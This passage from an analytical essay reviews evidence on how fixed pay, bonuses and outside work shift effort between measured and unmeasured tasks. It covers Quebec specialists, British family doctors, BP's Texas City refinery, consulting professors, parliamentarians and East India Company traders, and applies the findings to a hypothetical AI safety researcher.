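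Research doesn't fit that account. Neither scheme paid for it, yet the specialists who switched cut it by about 46 minutes a week and added 32 minutes of teaching and administration, probably because the half-day payment made the duties it covered more attractive than research. A fixed wage protects only the work that counts as part of the job. If Ruth's managers treat the search as something she may do once her real work is finished, her salary protects it no better than the half-day payment protected research in Quebec. However, paediatricians accounted for most of the decline in research, so the finding may not apply to other specialties.

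Fees fell by 59% on average, but the specialists still provided about 94% of the services they would otherwise have billed. Their baseline effort seems to have been high, although the remaining fees also gave them a reason to keep working.

The evidence has several weaknesses. A department joined the scheme only if its members voted unanimously to do so, and those who switched had already been billing less and teaching more than their colleagues. People who dislike the scheme might react differently if they had to join. The results cover only one full year after the change, and the increase in teaching and administration is only borderline significant. When Dumont and colleagues used general practitioners as the comparison group instead, the increase in time per service disappeared, although the general practitioners' working hours had already followed a different trend. The higher income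 also makes it hard to separate the effect of a fixed wage from that of a more generous one.

*Healthcare Quality by Specialists Under a Mixed Compensation System* (Echevin, Fortin and Houndetoungan, 2023) examined patient outcomes using records of 320,441 people from 1996 to 2016. Patients in departments that had joined the mixed compensation scheme stayed in hospital about three quarters of a day longer. Their risk of returning within 30 days with the same diagnosis was 17.8% higher, and their risk of dying at home within a year of discharge was 6.2% higher. Both risks were low to begin with, so these increases would mean roughly three or four more patients returning to hospital and two more dying per 1,000 discharged.

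Echevin and colleagues suggest that the daily payment affects doctors differently. Those who care a great deal about their patients can use the extra time to treat them better, while others can do the minimum for the same payment, especially if the head of department doesn't supervise them closely. The scheme's remaining fees may also have contributed, because most follow-up visits no longer earned a fee while many other services still did, which gave doctors a reason to favour those services. Completely fixed pay would remove that reason, but doctors could still do the minimum.

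Sicker patients may have gone to the departments that joined, since doctors paid by the day lose less income on slow, difficult cases. Echevin and colleagues adjusted for diagnosis and other illnesses, but the estimated increase in readmissions fell from about 22% to 18% when they allowed for differences among 80 hospitals instead of ten. Better data on each department might lower the estimate further. An earlier study by Echevin and Fortin, at a single teaching hospital, found longer stays but no general increase in readmissions.

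Together, the Quebec studies support the claim that a weaker reward for measured work frees time for unmeasured work, but they give much less support to the claim that people use this time well. A manager who wanted to know whether a fixed salary was protecting Ruth's search would therefore learn little from the hours she spent on it.

### British family doctors and the care that earned nothing

In 2004, the British health service began paying family doctors for meeting quality targets under a scheme called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Up to a quarter of their income depended on the scheme.

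Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, studied whether doctors neglected care that earned them no payment. At 148 English practices, they followed 23 activities that earned payments and 19 that didn't. The activities were either checks and tests, such as recording a patient's blood pressure, or prescriptions and vaccinations. Doran and colleagues used the trend from 2000 to 2003 to project how often doctors would have carried out each activity without the payments, and compared this with how often they actually did. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

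| Activity | First year of payments | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and tests that earned payments | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Checks and tests that didn't | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Prescriptions and vaccinations that earned payments | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Prescriptions and vaccinations that didn't | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Unrewarded care kept improving throughout. It showed no clear sign of neglect in the first year, but by the third it had fallen behind its earlier trend. An AI developer that tried bonuses for test suites for one year could therefore conclude too early that they don't harm other safety work.

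The shortfall depends on the projection, though. In 2000–01, 27.5% of patients with coronary heart disease had a record of a blood sugar test, and two years later 52.6% did. The projection for 2006–07 was 95.5%, and the actual figure was 85.9%. Such rapid progress usually slows as it approaches 100%, whether or not other activities are rewarded. Doran and colleagues used a statistical transformation to reduce this problem, but the scheme began across the whole country at once, so they had no practices outside it for comparison.

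Part of the gain in rewarded care may have come from better record-keeping. The share of stroke patients whose notes showed whether they smoked rose from 35% in 2002–03 to 86% two years later. Doctors may have asked many more patients about smoking, or begun to write down answers they already knew. Ruth could likewise raise her count of finished suites by splitting one into three.

Most of the unrewarded prescribing items concerned patient safety, usually by checking that doctors avoided an unsuitable drug. Doran and colleagues' figures give little support to their suggestion that the scheme, by emphasising recommended actions, may have drawn attention away from avoiding harmful ones. Five of the six items about avoiding a treatment hardly moved from their trend. The sixth, not giving antibiotics for coughs and similar infections, ended about eight points above its trend. The clear shortfalls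 were in treatments that doctors had to remember to provide, such as drugs for osteoporosis. Perhaps people neglect work that takes extra time sooner than they abandon a habit of caution. Ruth's search takes time, so it is more like prescribing osteoporosis drugs.

*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 studies of the scheme. A typical rewarded activity was 6.1 points above its earlier trend after one year but only 0.7 points above it after three. When payments for an activity ended, it typically fell 12.8 points below trend within three years. Where the review had figures for both the start and the end of payments, the fall was generally at least as large as the earlier gain. So an employer that introduces a bonus and later returns to fixed pay may not get back the effort it had before. The review's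 figures for care that never earned payments come from the study by Doran and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm that study's findings.

Scotland abolished the scheme in 2016 to reduce paperwork and free doctors' time for patients, while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two countries on 16 activities that had earned payments in both. Three years after the change, Scotland's performance was significantly worse relative to England's on ten of them. The two largest relative falls, 40 points for care plans for people with serious mental illness and 23 points for foot checks for people with diabetes, were in activities that doctors reported by ticking a box. Blood pressure control fell by 13 to 19 points, while flu vaccination showed no significant difference.

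These falls are hard to interpret. The blood pressure figures counted patients without a recent reading as failures, so some of the decline may reflect missing readings rather than worse health. More importantly for Ruth, the old scheme had rewarded all 16 of the activities measured, so Morales and colleagues couldn't see whether Scottish doctors used the time they saved to listen longer or to follow up an odd symptom. After any move from bonuses to fixed pay, the existing figures will show the losses but may miss any gains.

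The results may also depend on what replaces the payments. In one part of east London, 29 of 36 practices left the national scheme for a local one that promoted more holistic care. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) found a small but statistically significant reduction. However, the practices had chosen to leave, and the local scheme still included financial incentives.

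### Employers that rewarded both kinds of work

When workers neglect some tasks, employers often respond by measuring more things, according to IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work*. This also follows from the theory, because if a strong reward for one task draws people away from another, the employer has more reason to reward the second.

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (1999), in *Balancing Incentives*, tested this prediction on drug companies, whose scientists do both basic research and applied work on particular medicines. They found that companies that based promotion more heavily on basic research also rewarded applied success more strongly, through the way they divided research budgets. These rewards were weaker in companies with more centralised budgeting.

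The study shows that the two rewards tend to go together, but not that one causes the other or that the balance produces better medicines. Well-managed companies might be better at rewarding everything. Basic research is also easier to assess than Ruth's search, because outside scientists can read and judge published papers. A developer could strengthen the rewards for published safety research in the same way, but it would need a way to recognise good work before it could do this for the search.

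*Compensation Matters* (Bartel, Cardiff-Hicks and Shaw, 2013) studies a law firm that moved from strong individual incentives to rewards for leadership. Lawyers' billable hours are easy to count and bring in money at once, while training juniors and organising a team usually bring in nothing directly. After the change, team leaders spent more hours on work they couldn't bill to clients. The firm could see those hours in its records, but it is harder to tell from them whether the juniors learned anything. Similarly, Ruth's manager could count the hours she spent reviewing colleagues' work but not the mistakes she missed.

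Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey found in a 1998 study of Australian workplaces that people helped their colleagues less where promotion incentives were strong. If Ruth competes with her colleagues for one senior post, she has a reason to spend less time helping them improve their evaluations, even though none of them earns a bonus.

### Texas City and the wrong measure of safety

Measuring safety and rewarding staff for good results can go wrong, as it did at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas.

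On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007.

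The Baker panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls, cuts and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions caused by the plant itself. BP tracked injury rates closely, and the panel concluded that the company had mistaken improvement in these rates for evidence that its plants were safe. An injury rate depends mostly on common, minor accidents, so a company can lower it with handrails and protective gloves without repairing a faulty gauge on a tower.

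There had been warning signs at the tower. The US Chemical Safety Board, a government body that investigates industrial accidents, found that most of the tower's start-ups in the previous five years had involved abnormally high pressure and liquid levels. Managers hadn't investigated these start-ups as near misses, and the injury rate couldn't reflect them because nobody had been hurt.

The board also examined the refinery's bonus plan, in which cost accounted for half of the bonus and safety for a tenth. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries. Staff could therefore earn money by improving a safety figure, but that figure did not measure the danger that killed 15 people.

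Holmstrom and Milgrom's model explains why a bonus of this kind can do harm. In the earlier example, a bonus for the measured task halved Ruth's effort on the unmeasured one. If the measured task is preventing minor injuries and the unmeasured one is maintaining the plant, the bonus halves maintenance, just as a bonus for output would. Rewarding a measure of safety therefore doesn't necessarily reward safety, which matters most when the measure leaves out the worst dangers.

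In one respect a poor safety measure can do more damage than a reward for output, because it can reassure people who would otherwise ask questions. Record petrol production wouldn't convince anyone that a refinery was safe, and rising production may even make a manager worry about shortcuts. A falling injury rate looks like evidence of safety, but the rate itself may be misleading, because a bonus for few injuries gives staff a reason not to report them.

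The evidence doesn't establish that the bonus plan caused the explosion. The panel's task was to assess BP's safety management and culture, not to find the cause of the accident, and the safety board also pointed to cost-cutting, worn equipment and tired operators. The case is good evidence that managers can misread a safety measure. But investigators studied Texas City because it exploded, and other companies may have relied on injury rates just as heavily without a disaster, so we can't infer from this case how often such a misreading leads to an accident.

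The Baker panel recommended that BP measure process safety with a set of indicators. Some would count failures, such as leaks and fires, and others, such as overdue inspections, would show whether safeguards were working. These indicators measure the danger much more directly than an injury rate does, but staff could still rush an inspection to meet a deadline.

### Pay for output and injuries at work

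Adam Smith warned in the eighteenth century that workers paid by the piece were likely to overwork and ruin their health. In 2012, Keith Bender, Colin Green and John Heywood found support for this in European survey data. Workers on piece rates were five percentage points more likely to have been injured at work, after allowing for differences in the hazards of their jobs.

Such a comparison can mislead because people who don't mind risk may prefer both uncertain pay and dangerous work, and they might have as many accidents on a fixed wage. In *Performance Pay and Workplace Injury* (2015), Benjamin Artz and Heywood used American data that followed the same people over time, so they could compare each person's injuries in jobs with and without performance pay. The link between performance pay and injury remained after this comparison removed the effect of any lasting taste for risk.

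This is better evidence than a single survey, but people usually change their form of pay by changing jobs, and the new job may be more dangerous in ways the data don't record. Employers may also prefer piece rates for fast physical work, which is risky under any form of pay.

These workers were neglecting their own safety. If people will risk injury to earn more, they seem likely to risk harming strangers too. But some of the injuries probably came from tiredness and speed, not from a choice to skip a precaution. A researcher who hurries through an evaluation doesn't get hurt, so she lacks the factory worker's reason to slow down, though she may still fear the shame of missing something serious.

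### From refineries and clinics to AI developers

Of all these employees, the professors work most like Ruth. They plan their own weeks, care about their reputations and do some work that their employer can hardly assess. Measured results may influence Ruth more strongly, because she could lose her job after a few reviews with nothing to show, while tenured professors are hard to dismiss. But someone with $10 million in shares may care less than a professor about the pay rise from a promotion, though she may still want the authority.

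An AI developer could easily repeat the mistake at Texas City. Suppose it gave larger equity grants to safety teams whose models refused a higher share of harmful requests in a standard test. The teams could raise their scores by training the models on requests worded like those in the test. That would be real progress against careless misuse, as fewer cuts and falls were at the refinery. But the score would not measure whether a model could cause damage through an unusual combination of tools, and executives might treat a higher score as a reason to launch. Paying Ruth a "safety bonus" for good benchmark scores would then be no safer than paying her for meeting the launch date.

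The refinery's remedy is harder for an AI developer to copy. BP could have counted high liquid levels and broken gauges because engineers had known for decades that an overfilled tower is dangerous. A developer can also count warnings of known problems, such as unrepaired faults that someone has reported or evaluations skipped before a launch. But it can't list warnings of the failures Ruth is looking for, because nobody has imagined them yet.

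The medical evidence applies less well to Ruth's search. Doctors learn fairly soon how many of their patients recover, and an attentive department head can notice careless work. Ruth's search has neither check. If she did the minimum on a daily wage, her employer might not find out for years. But people who choose safety work may be unusually committed to it, and the Quebec specialists' small reaction to a large cut in fees suggests that professionals do much of their work for reasons other than the marginal payment.

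Researchers could detect neglect in British clinics only because doctors had been recording blood tests for years before anyone paid for other kinds of care. A developer that introduced bonuses for test suites would have no comparable history of its staff's searches. It could start one before changing anyone's pay, for instance by having staff log what they tried and asking an experienced colleague to read a random sample. The developer would have to keep the logs out of promotion decisions, or staff would have a reason to fill them with easy searches.

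## Studies of salaried people who also work outside

According to the theory, Ruth's Fridays at the non-profit could either harm her search or help it. Researchers have looked for such effects among professors, members of parliament, doctors, executives and employees with side businesses. The English East India Company also left records of an unusual case. Nearly all of these people chose their outside work, so they may already have differed from people who had none. Studies that follow the same person into and out of an outside job avoid much of this problem, but people may take a second job just when their first becomes less demanding.

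### American professors and the value of a reputation

A salaried professor who advises a company is in much the same position as Ruth. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu tested their argument about outside pay for reputation on a 1999 US government survey of about 18,000 college and university teachers. The survey recorded the share of working time each teacher spent on research and their yearly income from eight kinds of outside activity.

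The table's first column of figures shows the simple correlation between research time and income from each activity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The last column shows how much more or less a professor earned per year if she spent ten more percentage points of her time on research, after adjusting for salary, experience, hours of outside work, rank, field and institution.

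| Source of outside income | Correlation with research time | Average research time of those with such income | Income difference for ten more points of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking fees | 0.084 | 19.4% | +$13 |
| Royalties | 0.071 | 21.7% | +$37 |
| Grants | 0.069 | 28.4% | +$32 |
| Consulting | 0.050 | 15.7% | +$29 (not significant) |
| Legal or medical services | −0.024 | 11.0% | −$142 |
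| Own business | −0.045 | 8.9% | −$63 |
| Another academic institution | −0.071 | 8.2% | +$80 |
| Other employment | −0.112 | 7.6% | −$468 |

The pattern fits the argument fairly well, since conference organisers and publishers care about a scholar's reputation, while a professor's dental patients probably don't. But the relationships are very weak. A correlation of 0.05 means that research time accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in consulting income. With the other factors included, the link between research and consulting, the activity closest to Ruth's, is too small to distinguish from chance. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu point out that many professors reported no outside income, which pushes the estimates towards zero, and that others may have reported too little.

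They also looked at whether outside hours reduced research. The survey recorded only total outside hours, so they estimated how the effect of an hour differed by type of outside income. Among professors with only consulting income, ten hours a week of outside work was associated with a fall of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the share of time spent on research. The fall was about one point among those with only legal or medical income, and about half a point among those who reported outside hours but none of the eight kinds of income, whose work was presumably unpaid. Unpaid work therefore seems at least as harmful to the main job as paid consulting, though all three effects are small.

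The estimate for the unpaid group was more than five times as large before Casas-Arce and Hejeebu controlled for salary, experience, rank and field. Most of the apparent distraction arose because people who do a lot of outside work tend to hold posts with less research anyway. An employer that simply compared its staff with and without outside roles could overestimate the distraction for the same reason.

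Another weakness of the survey as a guide to Ruth's job is that it measured research as a share of working time, so a professor who cut her whole week by a fifth to make room for clients could still report the same share. It also can't show much about unmeasured work, because research is the part of a professor's job that outsiders see best. A professor who kept up her research output by refereeing carelessly or neglecting her students would look the same in this analysis as one who wasn't distracted by consulting.

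Able researchers probably publish more and also receive more invitations to give paid talks. Professors who earn more in speaking fees would then tend to publish more, even if every talk took a week away from their research. The survey covers a single year, so it can't show whether a professor did more or less research after the invitations began.

### Spanish professors and how much consulting is too much

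*The relationship between academic consulting and research performance*, by Rentocchini, D'Este and colleagues, measured output instead of time. It used administrative records for 2,678 academics who held research grants or contracts at five public universities in the Valencia region of Spain. Spanish law requires academics to arrange consulting through their university, so the records probably missed less consulting than a survey would. About 36% of the academics consulted at some point between 1999 and 2002. Rentocchini and colleagues then counted the papers that all the academics published in indexed journals in 2003 and 2004.

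The study matched each consultant with colleagues who hadn't consulted but had been about equally likely to, judging by experience, field, department, funding and past research awards. Over the two years, the consultants published between 1.5 and 1.8 fewer papers than their matches, a large difference given that the average for all the academics was six. The difference depended on the amount of consulting. Those with above-median consulting income published 2.9 fewer papers than similar colleagues who did none, while those below the median showed no significant loss.

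| Field | Papers over two years, heavy consultants compared with non-consultants |
|---|---|
| Natural and exact sciences | −4.1 |
| Engineering and technology | −4.0 |
| Social sciences and humanities | −0.5 |

These results are more convincing than the American survey because the consulting came first, but they still don't prove that it caused the loss. Academics with fewer awards for outstanding research were more likely to consult, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if clients invited the best people. Rentocchini and colleagues suggest that some researchers may turn to consulting because their research is going badly. They had no data on how many papers each person had published earlier, so the matching may have missed part of this difference. In that case, the figures overstate how much consulting reduced research.

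The two countries probably differ because the work differs. Spanish consulting contracts were mostly for solving a client's specific problem with existing knowledge, and many covered routine services such as testing and data analysis, which don't require a famous scientist. A non-profit that asks Ruth how to look for unknown failures wants her judgement, so work like hers is more likely to go to able people, as speaking fees seem to. A study of people like her would then tend to understate the harm from outside work, while the Spanish study probably overstates it.

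The difference between moderate and heavy consulting matters more for Ruth than the average does, and it fits the example in which four hours a week of outside work was worth allowing and fifteen wasn't. But the Spanish records give income, not hours. A well-paid expert can earn more than the median in a few days, and someone who advises for free would never be counted as a heavy consultant, however many evenings she spent on it.

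Publications are also among the best-measured parts of an academic's job. If heavy consulting reduces even the work that counts towards promotion, it could well reduce an academic's other work by more, but Rentocchini and colleagues had no measure of that other work.

### Members of parliament who miss votes

Members of parliament also receive a fixed salary, and many countries let them earn as much as they like elsewhere. Their parties can count the votes they attend but can't easily tell how carefully they read bills.

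*Moonlighting Politicians* (Gagliarducci, Nannicini and Naticchioni, 2009) used tax returns to study about 1,600 members of the Italian parliament between 1996 and 2006. On average, members earned €62,700 a year outside parliament, on top of a salary of €123,900, and missed 33% of votes without a legitimate reason. The standard deviation of outside income was €217,500, and a member who earned that much more than an otherwise similar colleague missed 2.9 percentage points more votes. Among members in their first term, the difference for the same extra income was 3.9 points.

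These effects are small for such large sums. At the average outside income, the main estimate implies less than one extra percentage point of absence. Party made far more difference, since members of the governing coalition missed 19% of votes and opposition members missed 49%. A government that could lose a vote makes sure its members attend.

Absence may also lead to outside income, because a politician who has lost interest in parliament has time to take on clients. To address this, Gagliarducci and colleagues used first-term members' pre-election earnings to predict what they could earn outside parliament afterwards, and the estimated effect rose to 5.2 points. This method works only if earlier earnings affect attendance solely through outside opportunities. A wealthy lawyer might skip votes because he doesn't need a political career, which would make the estimate too high.

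The effect also seems to depend on the type of politician. In related work on the same period, Naticchioni and Alessandro Fedele separated politicians suited to private business from those suited to public life. Better earning opportunities reduced attendance in the first group but not in the second. Biglaiser and Ma made a similar distinction between dedicated doctors and moonlighters in a theoretical model, and the findings on politicians offer some evidence that such a distinction exists in practice.

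In the Italian study's model, a ban on outside income also affects who enters parliament. It keeps away people who could earn a lot elsewhere, leaving members who are less able but fully committed. Without a ban, some more able people enter, but they spend less time on the job. The data are consistent with the model, because being elected seemed to increase what able people could earn outside.

### Why British politicians with second jobs attended more votes

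In the most careful study of politicians, having a second job did not appear to reduce attendance at votes. *Politicians' Private Sector Jobs and Parliamentary Behavior* (Weschle 2024) followed 845 members of the House of Commons from 2010 to 2016. Conservatives with second jobs attended fewer votes than other Conservatives (77.6% compared with 82.6%), but the same Conservative's attendance was on average 2.8 percentage points higher in years with a second job, after allowing for changes that affected everyone. Among Labour members, who earned much less from outside work, attendance didn't change significantly.

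The MPs who took second jobs were evidently people who attended less anyway. Their attendance rose while they had those jobs because most of the outside employers were in London, so members from distant constituencies were already in town. Among Conservatives from the third of constituencies farthest from London, attendance at votes rose by 5.6 percentage points while they had second jobs. Attendance did not change among those from closer constituencies. The distant members also became more likely to claim an allowance for a second home in London. The increase in attendance was limited to less important votes.

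Second jobs had a larger effect on written questions to ministries, which must answer them. A Conservative who would otherwise have asked the median 12 questions a year asked about 19 while holding a second job. Company directors and members who worked in law and finance accounted for much of the increase, and it was larger for ministries that spent more on contracts with private suppliers. The extra questions tended to ask for information about policy inside the department. Weschle concludes that they were probably related to the outside jobs.

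The timing only partly supports this. Some members began asking more questions in the year before they started their jobs, mostly in industries where members often had earlier ties to their future employer. The number of questions rose again once the job began and fell after it ended. Ganly, Lehner and colleagues (2025), in *Replication Report*, reproduced Weschle's results from his data and found that they held up under further checks.

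These politicians asked more questions when they had a second job, but some of that work served someone else, which a count of questions would not show. The same could happen with Ruth. If the non-profit is interested in models that deceive their users, she may spend more hours at her main job searching for deception and fewer on failures the non-profit has never mentioned. A log of her hours would show more time spent searching, and only someone who knew both organisations would notice that she was looking for a narrower range of failures.

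### German politicians and less visible work

Arnold, Kauder and Potrafke (2014), in *Outside earnings, absence, and activity*, found no clear link between outside earnings and absences or speeches in Germany's national parliament. But members with higher outside earnings made somewhat fewer spontaneous contributions to debates, submitted fewer formal questions to the government and took part in fewer group initiatives, such as draft laws.

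*Beeinträchtigen Nebeneinkünfte die politischen Tätigkeiten von Bundestagsabgeordneten?*, the German-language summary of the study, reports the size of these effects. The study covers 652 members between 2009 and 2013 and, like Weschle's, compares each member's activity across years. When a member's outside earnings rose by €17,140 (one standard deviation), their formal questions fell by 0.68 a year and their group initiatives by 1.06. The fall in spontaneous contributions was tiny and only borderline significant.

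Arnold, Kauder and Potrafke suggest that busy members protect the work people notice and cut back on work that fewer people see. Money may add to this tendency, because a German member can lose up to €100 of expenses for each recorded vote missed but loses nothing for not asking questions. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, attendance has a small positive α and questions have an α of zero. Outside work should therefore take time first from the unrewarded task, which is the pattern in the German figures.

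If Ruth behaves the same way, she will still deliver her test suites before the launch, so her manager will see no harm from her Fridays, but she will spend fewer hours on her search. This is the most worrying result among the studies of politicians, because an employer that checked only the measured work would find nothing wrong.

This evidence is also fairly weak. More than three quarters of the German members had no outside earnings, and many of the others declared the same amount every year, so the results depend on a small number of people whose earnings changed. Members declared their income in broad bands, and the top band covered everything above €7,000. When the researchers looked at each party separately, they found fewer questions only among the Social Democrats, and no significant fall in group initiatives in any party. British Conservatives asked more questions when they had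 second jobs, so members with outside work don't always cut formal questions first.

The three parliaments also differ in how outside employers use a politician's main job. A British politician who is also a company director could learn something useful for the company by asking a ministry about its plans. Where the main job offers nothing the outside employer wants, there is less reason to expect outside work to increase effort on the main job's unrewarded parts.

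### Doctors, executives and employees with side businesses

Public hospitals in many countries let salaried doctors treat private patients. Economists have written extensive theory about this, including models by Biglaiser and Ma, but there is much less evidence on which policies work. In their Cochrane review *Interventions to manage dual practice among health workers*, Kiwanuka and colleagues (2011) searched for rigorous evaluations of rules on doctors' second jobs and found none that met the review's standards, so the theory remains largely untested on doctors.

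Part of the difficulty is that hours worked don't measure every effect of outside work. A surgeon might work every hour of his public contract and still gain from a long public waiting list, since some of the patients on it will pay to see him sooner. A hospital that compared the hours of doctors with and without private practices would miss this. Ruth would face a similar conflict if the non-profit sold evaluations to developers whose own testing was poor, because she would then gain through her outside work from weaknesses she was supposed to fix at her employer.

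Executives who join other companies' boards are a less useful comparison, because most of them hold a lot of equity in their own company. Perry and Peyer (2005), in *Board Seat Accumulation by Executives*, examined how the share price of an executive's own company reacted to news of an outside board seat. Investors tended to react worse when the executive's own company seemed to have weak control over its managers. They could react well when the seat was at a company in a related industry, where the executive might learn something useful. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give more freedom to people who bear the consequences of their own performance. But share prices only reflect investors' expectations, and investors can't see how an executive spends her week any better than Ruth's employer can see how Ruth spends hers.

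Sessions and colleagues (2021), in *Do the Hustle!*, studied how side businesses affected ordinary full-time employees' performance in their main jobs. Running a business gave people a sense of control and put them in a good mood, which carried over into their main job and improved their performance there. Their thoughts also stayed on the side business, which hurt their performance, but by less than the good mood helped it.

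The balance between the two effects may depend on the task. Good humour probably helps with customers and colleagues, and it might make Ruth more patient when she reviews a weak evaluation. Reading logs for something nobody has seen before depends heavily on attention, so losing attention could outweigh the benefit of a better mood. Sessions and colleagues measured performance in ordinary jobs, where someone could judge it, so the balance they found may not hold for a search whose quality no one can see.

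### The East India Company's private traders

The English East India Company paid its overseas staff low, flat salaries, could barely supervise them, and let them run their own businesses during working hours. Theory warns against combining these conditions. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu describe how the combination worked in Bengal in the first half of the eighteenth century.

The company sent 303 employees there between 1700 and 1756 to buy goods such as cotton cloth for sale in London. A letter took at least seven months to arrive, so the directors couldn't tell at the time whether a buyer had paid too much or chosen badly. They promoted people strictly by seniority, and an employee had to wait 11 years to earn £40 a year, about the minimum for a middle-class family in England. Of those who joined between 1700 and 1724, 31% died within five years, before they could earn that much.

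The company's employees made most of their money from private trade within Asia. Hejeebu traced 1,493 payments that employees in Bengal sent home through the company between 1747 and 1756.

| Years of service | Average sent home per employee per year |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | £139 |
| 6–10 | £406 |
| 11–15 | £1,416 |
| 16–20 | £2,297 |

Richard Becher, who arrived in 1744, sent nothing home for eight years. In his last year, when he sat on the Calcutta council and served as the company's accountant, he sent £6,648.

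Employees' private trade depended on their jobs. The Mughal court had exempted the company from customs and inland taxes in Bengal in 1717, and employees insisted that the exemption covered their own goods. They also stored those goods in the company's forts and often moved them on its ships under armed guard. An employee who lost his post usually had a year to settle his affairs before the company sent him back to England. He lost most of his private income along with his salary, which mattered little by comparison.

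Let d be the increase in an employee's chance of dismissal if he neglects company business, w his salary and v the private income that ends with the job. Neglect then costs him, on average,

d × (w + v)

for each year he would otherwise have stayed. Suppose that d is 10%, w is £40 and v is £2,297. Neglect costs him about £234 a year. If he could continue his private trade after dismissal, v would drop out and neglect would cost him only £4. The private income was the same in both cases, and the threat of losing it made the difference.

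The East India Company's directors dismissed, suspended or transferred 40 of the 303 employees, and most of those who lost their posts were senior. A senior employee had a 23% chance of dismissal and recall to London. In *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, Hejeebu (2005) concluded that private trade and dismissals made the contracts work, while salaries and the bonds that employees posted before leaving England did little.

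Private trade was worth many times a salary, so it could meet Holmstrom and Milgrom's test for allowing side work even among staff on flat pay. The directors may also have permitted it partly because they could hardly have enforced a ban from seven months away.

Erikson and Bearman, who analysed 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833, take a less favourable view of private trade. They treat private trading by ship captains as malfeasance, meaning wrongdoing by people who were supposed to serve the company, but find that it helped create a dense trade network across the East that nobody had planned. The captains had different duties from the buyers in Bengal, so both accounts may be right. Private business can pull people away from what their employer asked them to do and still benefit the employer.

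The rise in payments with years of service is also hard to interpret. Those still in Bengal after 16 years had survived disease and avoided dismissal, and they may always have been the better traders. Some of the money they sent home was probably savings from earlier years. There is also no similar company without private trade to compare with, so we can't say how much less carefully the staff would have worked if the directors had banned private trade and paid proper salaries.

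Whether an outside role gives Ruth more reason to search depends on d. The directors could not see the bargaining in Bengal, but they could inspect the cloth when it reached London and compare it with the list they had sent out, so a buyer who neglected the company's business ran a real risk of discovery. Ruth's employer cannot inspect her search in this way, so d is close to zero, and so is its product with the value of even a very valuable outside role. Her employer can see whether she finished the test suites, so if dismissal would also end her work at the non-profit, she has a stronger reason to finish them but not to search.

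### Which group is most like Ruth

| Group | Pay in the main job | Can the employer measure the work? | Does success in the main job raise outside income? | Effect on the main job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US professors | Mostly fixed | Papers, yes; much of the rest, no | Yes for speaking and royalties; unclear for consulting | Little change in the share of time spent on research |
| Spanish professors | Mostly fixed | Papers, yes; much of the rest, no | Doubtful; weaker researchers consulted more | Fewer papers, but only among heavy consultants |
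| Italian politicians | Fixed | Attendance, yes; quality, no | The seat itself seems to help | Slightly more absences |
| British politicians | Fixed | Attendance and questions, yes; quality, no | Not tested | Conservatives attended more votes and asked more questions |
| German politicians | Fixed, with deductions for missed votes | Attendance and questions, yes; quality, no | Not tested | Attendance unchanged; fewer questions and initiatives |
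| Public doctors | Often fixed | Partly | Probably, through reputation with patients | No rigorous evaluation of rules on second jobs |
| Executives | Salary and equity | Partly, through company results | Probably | Investors' reactions varied |
| Employees with side businesses | Varies | Varies | Usually not | More energy, less attention, a small net gain |
| East India Company staff | Low and fixed | Goods, yes; daily work, no | Private trade required keeping the job | Not measured; the company kept the arrangement |

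Professors who consult are probably the closest group to Ruth, mainly because outsiders who want their advice judge them mostly by what they publish. Politicians, by contrast, face voters and party managers, and someone could unpack and inspect what the traders in Bengal produced. The comparison with professors is still imperfect, because a professor's client rarely competes with the university or sells a judgement on its work, whereas the non-profit might one day test her employer's models.

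The evidence on professors suggests that a few hours of advisory work a week do little harm to research and that a lot of consulting does more harm. Neither study measured the effect on confidential checking. Selection makes even the finding about a few hours uncertain, and it could also distort a developer's own figures. If the non-profit chose Ruth because her colleagues recommended her as a careful reviewer, her reviews will probably be better than average after a year of Fridays there, even if the outside work has made them slightly worse. To detect that decline, her employer would need to know how good her reviews were before she started.

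## What AI developer staff say and what recorded cases show

Researchers could compare professors' publications and politicians' votes with their outside income. Safety staff at AI developers leave few such records of their work, so we mostly rely on what they, and people with similar jobs at other technology companies, tell researchers and journalists. These accounts can show which work people think their employer rewards, and people plan their weeks around that belief even if it is wrong. But nobody has compared the accounts with a measure of the safety work, so they can't show how much safety work a company has lost.

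### What earned credit before 2023

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All did some "responsible AI" work, a broad term for efforts to make AI systems fair, explain their decisions and find out whom they might harm. Fourteen worked on it alone. Eleven volunteered for it on top of their official duties, so their work was baseline effort.

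One interviewee said many volunteers didn't know how to fit responsible AI work into their performance reviews. Interviewees most often said their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. Those in product teams often had to describe their responsible AI work in terms of clicks or new users, even though these measures had little to do with it. A few organisations, however, made responsible AI an explicit part of someone's paid job. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers, sometimes at risk to their own careers, had investigated possible bias in models close to launch.

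Rakova and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, and all of them were already doing the work. The sample did not include people who had given it up because it earned no credit, or who had never started. The interviews therefore probably understate how much effort the lack of reward discouraged.

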